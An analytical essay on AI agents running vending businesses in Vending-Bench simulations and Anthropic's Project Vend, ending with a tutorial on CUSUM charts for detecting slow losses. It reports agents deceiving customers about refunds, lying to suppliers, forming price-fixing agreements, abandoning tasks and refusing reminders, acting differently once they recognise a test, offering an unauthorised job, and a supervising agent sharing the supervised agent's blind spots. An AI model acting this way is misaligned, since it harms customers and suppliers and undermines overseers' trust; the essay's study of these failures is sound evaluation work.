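The human beat every model's worst run and was still selling at the end, but the human's run was shorter than most. A rough calculation from the table gives average gains per simulated day of about $5 for the human, $14 for Sonnet and $4 for o3-mini. One person's result can't show how much human results vary. The paper predicts that they would vary much less than the models' results, partly because the human thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any number of attempts.

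### The agent that reported its daily fee to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run covered about 18 simulated days. It began with an ordinary order, and the supplier's confirmation included an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, Sonnet told its sub-agent to stock the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the sub-agent found nothing in storage and reported errors.

Sonnet did not wait and check again. It also got the rules wrong, treating ten days without sales as the condition for failure, when the real condition was ten days without paying the fee. At message 190, it searched the web for emergency contacts at a vending machine company. Three messages later, it wrote to a nonexistent "Executive Team" about the business's imminent collapse, and by message 245 it had announced that the business was closing.

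The simulation has no way to close the business, so it kept charging Sonnet $2 a day. Because Sonnet treated the business as closed, it interpreted the charges as theft. It first complained about unauthorised fees, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

Sonnet then received an automatic reminder to continue its mission. It refused, saying "the business is dead", and answered further reminders with imitation crime records. One listed $24 as stolen and $476 as still at risk. Later Sonnet said the business was impossible under the laws of physics. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply.

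A reviewer would have approved the first instruction to stock the machine, because the supplier had given that day as the delivery date. That mistake would have set Sonnet back only half a day if it had checked storage again. Closing the business with most of its money left is far harder to defend.

### One misunderstanding or many small errors

The $476 in Sonnet's crime record matches its worst final net worth in the table, so both figures very probably come from the same run. If so, that run lost $24, or 12 daily fees, while the average Sonnet run gained $1,718. Nearly all the damage was therefore profit the shop never made, and a chart of its balance would have shown only a slow decline of $2 a day.

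Backlund and Petersson found that runs usually began to fail when an agent assumed that goods had arrived while they were still on the way. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up and wrote that it had only a few dollars left, when it still had about half its starting money. In the worst o3-mini run, the model looked for someone who could fix the delivery. It later began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them correctly, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

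In one Haiku run, the agent checked storage once, before its order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then wrote to the supplier every day. It threatened legal action, first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's, and its demands reached $30,926.50, including $272.50 for the goods, which it already had, and $154 for 77 days of fees.

Haiku made at least 77 decisions, if a decision is counted each time an agent acts and could have acted otherwise. It could have looked in storage on any of those days. But all 77 decisions followed from the same false belief, and correcting it once would have ended the loss. When a café wastes $10.60 on each of ten deliveries, there is no single false belief whose correction would end the waste.

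Some runs did lose money gradually. GPT-4o mini sold more units on average than the human but set its prices too low. The averages imply a profit of roughly 58 cents per unit before the daily fee, compared with $1.39 for the human. Over 473 units, that difference comes to about $380. The true loss was smaller because higher prices would have reduced sales, but it grew with each unit sold.

Sonnet's most successful run also had a gradual problem. When the machine ran low, Sonnet ordered new products instead of using the ones already in storage, so its stock grew throughout the run. This resembles the forgotten orders in the Stockholm café, except that the problem didn't show in the score, which counted unsold stock at full cost. Only one of the ten Sonnet and o3-mini runs finished with more than $500 in cash.

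The best o3-mini runs declined gradually rather than breaking down suddenly. Their net worth rose at first, then levelled off as the agent used its tools less and less, waiting from one day to the next without restocking. Towards the end there were no sales, and the daily fee slowly reduced the balance. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, removing the fee did not increase sales, and the paper describes the model as stuck in loops of waiting.

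Most of the failures in the paper therefore came from a single misunderstanding rather than an accumulation of small errors. The evidence is limited because the authors read the logs themselves, print excerpts from only a few runs, and do not divide each run's loss among its decisions. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper about a newer vending simulation, argues that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It lists one successor, Business Arena, that traces gains and losses to individual actions. Applying that method to the original Vending-Bench logs would show how much of each loss was gradual.

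### Whether the agents ran out of memory

In 2025, the founders of Andon Labs tested whether a limited context window explained the breakdowns. For each of the nine models, they compared the average day the window filled up with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled up. Andon Labs later blamed the same limit for repeated orders at the Stockholm café.

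The paper concludes that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", which goes further than this test allows. With only nine averages, a correlation of 0.167 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The test also only examines whether models get worse as the text they have to read grows longer. Forgetting would cause failures only once the context window is full, and seven of the nine models did stop selling after that point.

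The logs are better evidence than the correlation. Sonnet's run involving the FBI had gone wrong by message 190, when its context window was probably not yet full, and the paper's account of the failure does not involve a lost message. Sonnet's mistake was to assume that an expected delivery had already arrived.

GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory when tested with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents also made poor use of their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never reread one, while the human wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers and used them.

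### Version 2 and the scores of 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but makes trading harder. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Even honest suppliers bargain hard, and any supplier can deliver late or go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time, but the agent has better tools for notes and reminders.

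Each run now lasts a full simulated year and is scored only on the final bank balance, so scores are not comparable with those from the original test. Under the new rule, nine of the ten original runs by Sonnet 3.5 and o3-mini would have counted as losses, although an agent that knew the rule would presumably have sold its stock before the end.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has the newest Arena results, from four games in September.

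| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the September Arena games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | did not take part |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | did not take part |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | did not take part |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | did not take part |

The best recent models no longer lose money in this simulation. The leaderboard gives a margin beside each average score, such as ± $2,094 for Opus 5, which can help reveal whether the average hides a disastrous run. If one of Opus 5's five runs had ended at $500 or less, its average of $11,182 would have a standard error of at least $2,670 and an even larger standard deviation. The same calculation rules out a losing run for every model in the leaderboard's top ten in late September, provided the margins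 are standard errors or standard deviations.

Weaker models may still lose money. The leaderboard page covers 63 models, and one of its charts includes "only profitable models", so presumably some were not profitable. The scores leave out the cost of running the model, which at Andon Market was as large as the store's revenue. A simulated year takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $600 to $1,000 at an assumed $10 per million. The best models' profits would easily cover this.

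Profitable agents can still make the small mistakes that cost earlier agents money. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as saying that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, paying $2.40 for a can of soda and $6 for an energy drink. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's score, though nobody has reported a person doing so. If the estimate is right, most of these agents' losses are missed profits, which a bank balance does not show.

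### Refunds, suppliers and agreed prices

The agents made some of their profit by treating customers, suppliers and rivals dishonestly. Andon Labs, which has the logs, is the original source for these incidents, though journalists and other websites have retold many of them.

Claude Opus 4.6 held the record when Anthropic released it in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. In its review of the year, quoted by Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it counted "refund avoidance" among its successes and claimed that this had "saved hundreds of dollars". Savings of $200 to $900 would be 2% to 11% of its average final balance.

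Refusing a refund is not always wrong, because a customer may be making up the fault, but that does not excuse falsely telling a customer that the money is on its way. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.7 went further than its predecessor and paid none of the hundreds of refund requests it received, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid all of them.

Suppliers lost money as well. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from one by falsely claiming to be "a loyal customer ordering 500+ units monthly exclusively from you", according to Claude World. The model had been buying from competitors, and it ordered from that supplier only once more. It also invented competing quotes of 50 to 80 cents for chips.

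In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded rivals to charge the same prices. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 proposed $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water. The price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping its cheap ones secret, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals that had run short.

Later models did not change in a consistent direction. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fewer price agreements, no deception and lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then describes a return to the older behaviour. Claude Fable 5 made up a cheaper competing distributor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing agreements in 9 of 12 runs.

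The three models tested in September made no agreements on prices, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented past prices and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. When a supplier mistakenly sent Grok 4.7 the same shipment twice, Grok did not tell the supplier and wrote this down as a policy.

It isn't clear how much the dishonesty contributed to the scores. When each model ran alone, Opus 4.7 made about $3,400 more than GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 beat it in the Arena while paying its refunds and quoting real prices to suppliers, though it did join price agreements. Balances given by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, put Claude Opus 5 second in July's Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. The headline of the article TechFeed relays, however, says that Opus 5 colluded with rivals to win a year-long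 simulation.

### Losses that the balance does not show

When a shop doesn't pay a refund it owes, its balance is higher by the amount the customer loses. Suppose an agent ignores 300 valid requests for $2.50 each over a year. Its balance ends the year $750 higher than if it had paid them, and each refund is only about 0.3% of that total. The losses accumulate slowly, as they do in a shop that grants too many discounts, but here the customers bear them.

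Vending-Bench 2 counts only cash, so $750 in unpaid refunds adds as much to a shop's score as $750 in earnings. A balance sheet that listed the refunds as debts would subtract the $750 from the shop's profit. The money GPT-6 Sol owed for unpaid goods is a similar debt.

The harm from price agreements is harder to measure because nobody owes the customers anything afterwards. In the earlier soda example, if competition brought the price down to $1.50, the machines would sell about 14 cans a day and make $7 between them. If the agents agreed on $2.50, they would sell about 6 cans and make $9. The agents would gain $2 a day, while six customers would each pay a dollar more and eight would go without a drink. The customers would therefore lose at least three times what the agents gained, but each might notice only a slightly expensive soda.

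In all these cases, an owner who watched only the balance would think the agent was doing well. The earlier breakdowns, by contrast, were visible in the accounts, since two months without sales is a clear sign of a problem.

### Whether the models knew it was a simulation

One objection to this evidence is that a model may treat simulated customers differently from real ones, just as a person who bluffs at poker does not necessarily cheat shopkeepers. The instructions also encourage ruthlessness. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) quotes the order to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the bank balance, and the agent is told that it will be judged on nothing else.

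There is good evidence that some models recognised the test. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", according to a slide from a talk by Lukas Petersson, posted by the developers' conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). The objection seems correct for at least that payment. The slide also states that models behave differently in simulation.

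Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test in more detail. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, it remembered from the original paper that every product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It then placed only orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. Recognising a simulation can therefore make an agent timid as well as ruthless, and here it probably cost the agent money.

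The objection does not explain why the models behaved so differently. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 faced the same kind of customers under the same rules, but only GPT-5.5 paid refunds. It may have been less aware of the simulation, or it may have been aware and paid anyway. In his slide, Petersson proposes making the simulation more realistic or testing models in the real world.

Andon Labs already operates real vending machines, so it could compare how often the same model pays valid refunds to real and simulated customers. If a model refunded the real customers and ignored the simulated ones, that would largely confirm the objection. The comparison would need recent models, because Claudius, which gave real customers too much, ran on much older ones.

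## What a supervising agent and fixed procedures changed in Project Vend

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs largely stopped Claudius from losing money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results for 2025, which shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October on. But the two companies made so many changes that it is hard to tell which was responsible.

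### The changes and the losses they targeted

Anthropic states the purpose of the cost display, the payment links and the supervising agent. The other purposes in the table are inferred from Claudius's earlier mistakes.

| Change | Loss it might prevent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5, in place of 3.7 | Bad judgment of every kind |
| Purchase cost always visible beside the stock | Sales below cost |
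| Records of customers, suppliers and orders | Forgotten orders and invented promises |
| Payment links, so that customers can pay before Claudius orders | Goods bought for someone who then refuses to pay |
| Required checks of price and delivery time | Low prices based on guesses, and late deliveries |
| A supervising agent, Seymour Cash | Discounts and gifts to anyone who asked |

The inventory system can show what an item cost only after Claudius has bought one, so Claudius used to guess when an employee asked for something the shop had never stocked. Claudius must now run checks on these requests. According to Anthropic, the checks led it to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, which Anthropic considers more realistic. The promised delivery date also affects profit, because a customer whose order is days late has a good reason to ask for a refund.

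Payment links remove the advantage customers had when they paid on collection. A customer who has to pay first can still ask for a discount, but if Claudius refuses, the shop loses only the sale.

In phase two, several branches of Claudius also worked in parallel, each concentrating on one conversation and sharing some memory with the others. This change is not in Anthropic's report. Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund described it in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, where he said a single Claudius had previously had to jump between perhaps ten Slack conversations about ten different purchases. He presented the change mainly as a way to improve customer service, but it probably also reduced mix-ups between orders.

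Andon Labs added a second agent, Seymour Cash, in direct response to the discounts. Lukas Petersson, the other founder, said in the same interview that Claudius did not put the finances first, so the company instructed Seymour to prioritize profit above all. Seymour set goals such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on Slack. In one message, Seymour required its own approval for every financial decision and banned margins below 50%, which meant charging at least twice an item's cost.

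In that message, Seymour miscalculated the revenue still needed to meet the quarterly target. The target was $15,000 and revenue so far was $2,649.20, which leaves $12,350.80, but Seymour put the gap at $12,287.25. The error of about $64 was harmless, but calculating the gap in a spreadsheet would have prevented it.

### Fewer discounts and more refunds

After Anthropic added Seymour, the supervising agent, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that a discount reduces the profit on a sale, while a refund or credit gives up the revenue entirely.

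These figures count concessions, not dollars, so they leave open whether the shop gave away less money overall. Let D, G, R and C be the amounts it used to lose through discounts, gifts, refunds and credits. If the average size of each kind stayed the same, the new total is:

0.2D + 0.5G + 3R + 2C

The new total is higher than the old one whenever 2R + C is greater than 0.8D + 0.5G. The table applies Anthropic's percentages to an imaginary shop.

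| Concession | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 | 100, costing $200 | 20, costing $40 |
| Gifts worth $5 | 20, costing $100 | 10, costing $50 |
| Refunds of $8 | 10, costing $80 | 30, costing $240 |
| Store credits of $8 | 10, costing $80 | 20, costing $160 |
| Total | $460 | $490 |

An owner who monitored only discounts would see an 80% reduction and miss that the shop now gives away $30 more than before. But if the shop had started with two refunds and two credits, the same percentage changes would have reduced the total it gave away from $332 to $170. Without the original counts and amounts, nobody outside the project can tell which case is closer to Claudius's.

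Seymour's rules may have encouraged the switch. The 50% minimum applied to prices, and a refund leaves the price unchanged. An item that cost $5 and sold for $10 still meets the rule on paper after Claudius returns the $10. The goal of making no sales at a loss has the same gap if it only compares price with cost. Store credit is even harder to notice, because the shop's cash does not fall when Claudius grants it. The shop bears the cost later, when the customer takes goods without paying.

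A less worrying explanation is that the shop grew as it expanded to new locations. If sales tripled, refund requests would triple even if the proportion of dissatisfied customers stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't specify whether it adjusted the counts for sales. If it didn't, and sales grew, discounts fell further relative to sales than the counts show. Some refunds are also owed, and refusing them would have been the same kind of dishonesty that later models showed in simulation. Andon Labs included customers who demand costly refunds in Vending-Bench 2 partly because of its experience with real machines.

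Seymour refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. That implies more than 800 approvals and a refusal rate of roughly 11%. If every request had been for $5, the refusals would have saved around $500 and the approvals would have cost around $4,000.

Seymour may have supervised well despite the high approval rate. A manager should approve most requests from a clerk who asks only for sensible exceptions, and the 100 refusals could have prevented large losses if they were of the most expensive requests. Anthropic has not published the amounts. If the 800 approvals were for a few dollars each, however, small losses would have accumulated slowly even though Seymour had approved every one.

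### How much credit the procedures deserve

Anthropic ranks the required checks among the most effective changes. It concludes that Seymour, the supervising agent, was not much help and might have been a hindrance, and that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour.

The case for the checks is fairly good because Claudius looked up costs before it quoted prices, and its quotes went up. Each sale at a higher price earns more, as long as the customer still buys. The approvals and extra refunds directly support the case against Seymour.

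But there was no control group, and the changes overlapped. Seymour was probably at work by September, because its message about the $15,000 target refers to the third quarter. The unbroken run of profits began in October. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and the new model could explain October's results about as well as the new procedures could, although Anthropic's report does not give the date Claudius switched to it.

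Anthropic acknowledges that its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Some had moved on to other schemes, such as trying to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price. If staff asked for half as many discounts and Claudius granted the same proportion as before, discounts would fall by half without any improvement in the agent. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report the number of discounts requested as well as the number granted.

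The Wall Street Journal's reporters were new customers for the phase-two setup, and they fooled it with forged board minutes. This suggests that it had run smoothly in Anthropic's offices partly because of who its customers were there.

A shop can also make a profit each week while losing money on every sale of one product. According to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's product chart, branded stress balls had a margin above 40%, while each branded hat sold at a 50% loss. If that percentage is a share of the sale price, a hat sold for $10 had cost the shop $15. Anthropic is not entirely sure why the hats were so cheap. Its report mentions the cost display only in connection with Claudius, not the merchandise agent Clothius, so perhaps neither agent compared the hats' cost with their price. Even the stress balls, the most popular custom product, may have missed Seymour's 50% minimum.

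Anthropic could have run a better test with the machines it had. It could have put Seymour in charge of New York for a month while London ran without a supervisor, then swapped them, using the same model and prompts in both. Comparing all concessions as a share of sales would have given a reasonable estimate of Seymour's effect. The swap matters because one office might have more people who try to trick the machine.

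### Why the supervisor agreed with the agent it supervised

Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says this is why they shared many blind spots. A second check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose Claudius and Seymour would each grant 20% of the requests they should refuse. If their mistakes were independent, only 4% of bad requests would get past both. If the same stories persuaded both, 20% would get through, and Seymour would catch none of Claudius's mistakes.

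Copies of one model have had the same training, so a hard-luck story that persuades one will tend to persuade the other. Different instructions can make them behave differently, and at first they did. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour started out very strict, but would then make an exception when Claudius explained that a particular customer was in a difficult situation. After enough discussion, the two agents would reach the same view.

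Petersson hypothesizes that both agents were still helpful assistants underneath. As they talked for hours, their context windows filled with each other's messages and contained less about the shop. This would also help explain the nights they spent exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". One of those messages gave the session's length as 12 hours and 47 minutes.

Seymour also relied on Claudius for its information, so it heard about the customer's difficult situation from the agent that wanted to grant the discount. A supervisor built on another company's model would have had the same problem, so changing the model might not have been enough. Neither company has published a test of this, and Backlund said Andon Labs had not explored combinations of agents enough.

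A rule enforced by software is harder to get around through persuasion. A checkout that rejects any price below cost will do so whatever reason the customer gives. But Seymour's authority depended on Claudius reading and obeying its messages. By 2026 the agents could buy from Amazon themselves, and Backlund described Seymour ordering Claudius to let Seymour handle a purchase. Claudius had already started the checkout and missed the message, so it announced that it had placed the order. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders.

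Claudius had been unsure who its supervisor was. During a vote on the new supervising agent's name, one employee convinced Claudius that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, so the suggestion received 164,000 votes. Another persuaded it that the vote was for the job, and it declared him chief executive. Petersson remembers the man resigning the next day, while Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take back control.

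The arrangement seems to have improved since. According to Backlund, with the latest Sonnet model, Seymour develops new products, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handles daily requests and is less likely to set prices too low. He added that this made the old supervision less necessary. This is only one founder's impression, but it supports the view that better models explain much of the improvement.

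### An onion contract and a $10 wage

Neither the checks nor the supervisor prevented two small agreements that could have had legal consequences. In the first, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Anthropic quotes Seymour's proposed terms, which covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions directly in January, and the shop would pay the customer the difference if the price had risen or collect it if the price had fallen.

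Seymour had found wholesale prices between 50 and 80 cents. The shop would have owed $60 at 80 cents, and $260 if the price had doubled. The quoted terms include no fee for taking this risk, so the shop would have been betting on the price of onions rather than earning a margin on them.

An employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that Anthropic says bans contracts of this kind, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Anthropic does not explain its legal reasoning, and a court might treat a private deal with one customer differently from trading on an exchange. But neither agent had asked whether the contract was legal, and Seymour had already suggested using the same approach for other bulk goods.

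The second case began when an employee reported seeing people take things from the fridge without paying. Claudius offered this employee $10 an hour to become its security officer. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and said Seymour would have had to approve the hire anyway, but Seymour's record of approvals made that a weak safeguard.

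Ten hours of guarding would have cost $100, which few spending limits would block. An employer that pays too little can also owe back pay and penalties, which would not appear in the accounts until someone complained. Checking costs and delivery times would not have helped with either agreement, because the danger came from the kind of contract, not its price. Staff stopped both because they could read the conversations on Slack and happened to know the law. In an ordinary business, an agent might negotiate with a customer by private email that nobody else reads.

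### Whether people could do better

In June 2026, Petersson made a much stronger claim for the vending machine. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that after six months it was doing so well that it became a bit boring, and that after a year he did not "actually think humans can do much better".

The first part has some support, since Anthropic's weekly results turned steadily positive about six months after the spring of 2025. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) also describes the vending business as eventually profitable. Neither article includes profit figures, and Anthropic's chart ends in December 2025. No published figures support the comparison with people.

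Petersson told Latent Space, however, that models were still "way worse" than a human in the simulated version, and the company's estimate for a strong human strategy is still about four times the best model's score.

Both of Petersson's statements could be true if skill makes little difference to what a real office fridge earns. In an earlier interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Backlund said any adult could run the simulated business, and that even a simple algorithm could do it by reordering whatever sold well. A competent agent and a competent person might then earn about the same from crisps and soda. But much of Claudius's trade was in unusual special orders, where comparing suppliers and bargaining increases profit, and a person might have a larger advantage.

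Fortune ran its own trial of another Andon Labs agent, Vendo. Before the conference where Petersson spoke, about 25 of the magazine's journalists asked Vendo to buy supplies for attendees. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, the sort of trick that had worked in the newsroom. But it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they were not. Lichtenberg said it then panicked and ordered everything the night before, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things at once.

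## How a slow loss can be detected while it is happening

A shop that loses 50 cents on each of 40 sales a day loses $20 a day, or $600 over a 30-day month. If the owner has told the software to ask for approval above $50, it never asks about these sales, because none of them comes near that limit. The software would still have to ask before making a large purchase, such as a $2,100 order for metal cubes.

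The owner can notice a loss of $20 a day by keeping a running total of profit, which adds each day's loss to the earlier ones. But luck also moves that total. Suppose the shop's daily profit has a standard deviation of $40, meaning that it typically differs from the average by about that much. Over four days, luck typically moves the total by about $80, which is also how much the shop has lost. After 16 days the shop has lost $320, while luck typically moves the total by about $160. The loss grows in proportion to the number of days, but the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number, so a slow loss eventually becomes large enough to detect.

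### A running total of bad days

In 1954, E. S. Page published a method for spotting such a change early, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. Factories use it to notice when a process drifts slightly off its setting. In *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024) mention its use for controlling the moisture in tobacco. They say it detects small and moderate shifts better than the older kind of chart, which judges each sample separately.

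For a shop, the chart keeps one number, S, and updates it every day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + m − xₜ − k)

Here m is the normal daily profit, xₜ is the profit on day t, and k is an allowance. S starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

The table follows a shop that normally makes $100 a day, with an allowance of $10.

| Day | Profit | Shortfall | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
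|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115 | −$15 | −$25 | $0 |
| 2 | $60 | $40 | $30 | $30 |
| 3 | $85 | $15 | $5 | $35 |
| 4 | $40 | $60 | $50 | $85 |
| 5 | $95 | $5 | −$5 | $80 |
| 6 | $130 | −$30 | −$40 | $40 |

Profit on day 5 was slightly below normal, but the total still fell because the shortfall was smaller than the allowance. The allowance lowers the total by $10 a day on average, so the total rises steadily only if profit has a lasting fall of more than $10 a day. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets the allowance at half the shift the chart is meant to detect, which is $10 for a fall of $20.

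The total also never drops below zero. Without that rule, a shop that made an extra $1,000 in the spring could then lose $20 a day for 50 days before the total returned to its starting point. Bourazas explains that a negative sum contains no useful information, since it only means that recent results look normal.

### An alarm after about 17 days

The owner of the shop in the first example sets the allowance at $10 and the threshold at $200. Two averages matter: how long the chart takes to notice a fall of $20 a day, and how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay give an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund that answers both, provided that each day's profit is independent of the others and follows a normal distribution:

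average days to an alarm = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

The owner converts each amount to standard deviations by dividing it by $40, which gives a fall of 0.5, an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 5. Δ is the fall minus the allowance, and b is the threshold plus 1.166.

After the fall, Δ is 0.25, b is 6.166 and 2Δb is 3.083. The formula gives a detection time of (0.046 + 3.083 − 1) / 0.125, or 17.0 days. By then the shop has lost about $341. If profit has not fallen, Δ is −0.25, and the formula gives (21.82 − 3.083 − 1) / 0.125, or about 142 days between false alarms.

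The approximation seems accurate enough. Knoth's statistical software documentation, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts*, lists published results of 36.71 and 2,071.51 for a chart with the same values of Δ and a threshold twice as high. Siegmund's formula gives 36.69 and about 2,074.

A fall of $10 a day equals the allowance, so Δ is zero and the formula would divide by zero. In that case the delay is b², or 38.0 days. Halving the daily loss more than doubles the delay, so the shop loses $380 before the alarm instead of $341.

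| Fall in daily profit | Average days to an alarm | Average loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 7.3 | $293 |
| $20 | 17.0 | $341 |
| $10 | 38.0 | $380 |
| $5 | 68.2 | $341 |
| None | 141.9 | None |

The chart therefore limits the loss to roughly $300 to $400 whether the money goes quickly or slowly, but the alarms in the last few rows are harder to trust. At $5 a day, a real alarm comes only about twice as soon as a false one, so an owner who checked the shop and found nothing obvious would probably blame bad luck.

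Adjusting the chart to look for smaller falls hardly helps, because the shop's profit varies too much from day to day. With an allowance of $5 and a threshold of $275, false alarms are about as frequent as before, and the chart detects the $10 fall after 36.5 days instead of 38.

Claudius lost about $6.60 a day on average in Anthropic's office. This chart takes about 56 days to raise an alarm for a fall of that size, three weeks longer than Anthropic charted the shop's value. But the real shop's profits may have varied by much less than $40 a day, which would have made the loss easier to detect.

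A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real loss. At $100, the chart detects the $20 fall after 8 days, when the shop has lost $159, but it raises a false alarm about every 27 days. Raising the threshold to $300 reduces false alarms to one every 567 days, but the chart then takes 27 days to detect the fall, by which time the shop has lost $535.

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay weigh the cost of checking against the losses that occur before anyone notices. Suppose each false alarm takes $80 of the owner's time. Lowering the threshold from $200 to $100 then adds about $2.36 a day in false alarms and saves $182 each time profit really falls. The lower threshold is worthwhile if profit falls more often than about once every 77 days, which is plausible for an agent like Claudius but unlikely for a reliable clerk.

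The time between false alarms also varies widely. A chart that raises a false alarm every 142 days on average has nearly a one-in-five chance of raising one in any given month.

Charting a steadier figure would help more than any of these adjustments. Suppose the owner charts the total of each day's concessions, and that total has a standard deviation of $10. A rise of $20 a day is then two standard deviations instead of half of one. With an allowance of $10 and a threshold of about $17, false alarms remain as rare as before, and the chart detects the rise in two or three days, after a loss of about $50. Actual results would differ because concessions don't follow a normal distribution. Many days have none, and an occasional day has a large one, such as a free tungsten cube.

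### What counts as a normal day

The chart requires m, the normal daily profit, which the owner of a new shop doesn't know. Suppose the owner estimates it with the average of the first 16 days. If daily profit has a standard deviation of $40, that average has a standard error of $10, so it will be wrong by at least $10 about one time in three.

If the estimate is $10 too high, an ordinary shop looks like one whose profit has fallen by $10, and the chart raises a false alarm every 38 days instead of every 142. If the estimate is $10 too low, a real fall of $20 looks like a fall of $10, so the alarm takes 38 days and the shop loses $760 in that time.

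Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, examined a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 100 observations on average. Even with 1,000 past observations to set the normal level, the true average interval between false alarms differed substantially from one chart to the next. Their remedy draws repeated samples from the past data to estimate how wrong the normal level might be, then adjusts the threshold to give a 90% chance that the average interval is at least 100 observations. This adjustment makes the chart somewhat slower to detect a real change.

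*An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 baseline samples for anyone who needs a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Its chart is more specialised and meant for short factory runs, so the number may not apply exactly. But a shop that gets one sample a day would need more than three months to collect 100, and the first phase of Project Vend lasted about five weeks.

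Another approach is the self-starting chart, which the statistician Douglas Hawkins introduced in 1987. It begins after a short warm-up and keeps updating its estimate of the normal level as results come in. Some statisticians argue that two people with different warm-up data will get false alarms at different rates. *CUSUM ARL* (2019) replies that they misunderstand how the chart starts, and that the method solves the estimation problem completely.

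Every version of the chart relies on the warm-up period being normal. If an agent gives away $20 a day from the day the shop opens, the estimate of normal profit already includes the loss, and the chart will not detect it. Claudius offered most of its customers a 25% staff discount, and Anthropic's chart covers only 35 days, so there may never have been a healthy period to compare with.

An owner can instead set m at the profit the business plan requires, or at zero. The chart then measures the shortfall against that target, so it also detects a constant deficit. Based on rough figures for its sales and margin, Andon Market was losing about $6,100 a month after rent, or about $200 a day. With a target of zero, an allowance of $10 and a threshold of $200, the alarm would have come on the second day, but the founders would have learned nothing new from it because they already expected a loss.

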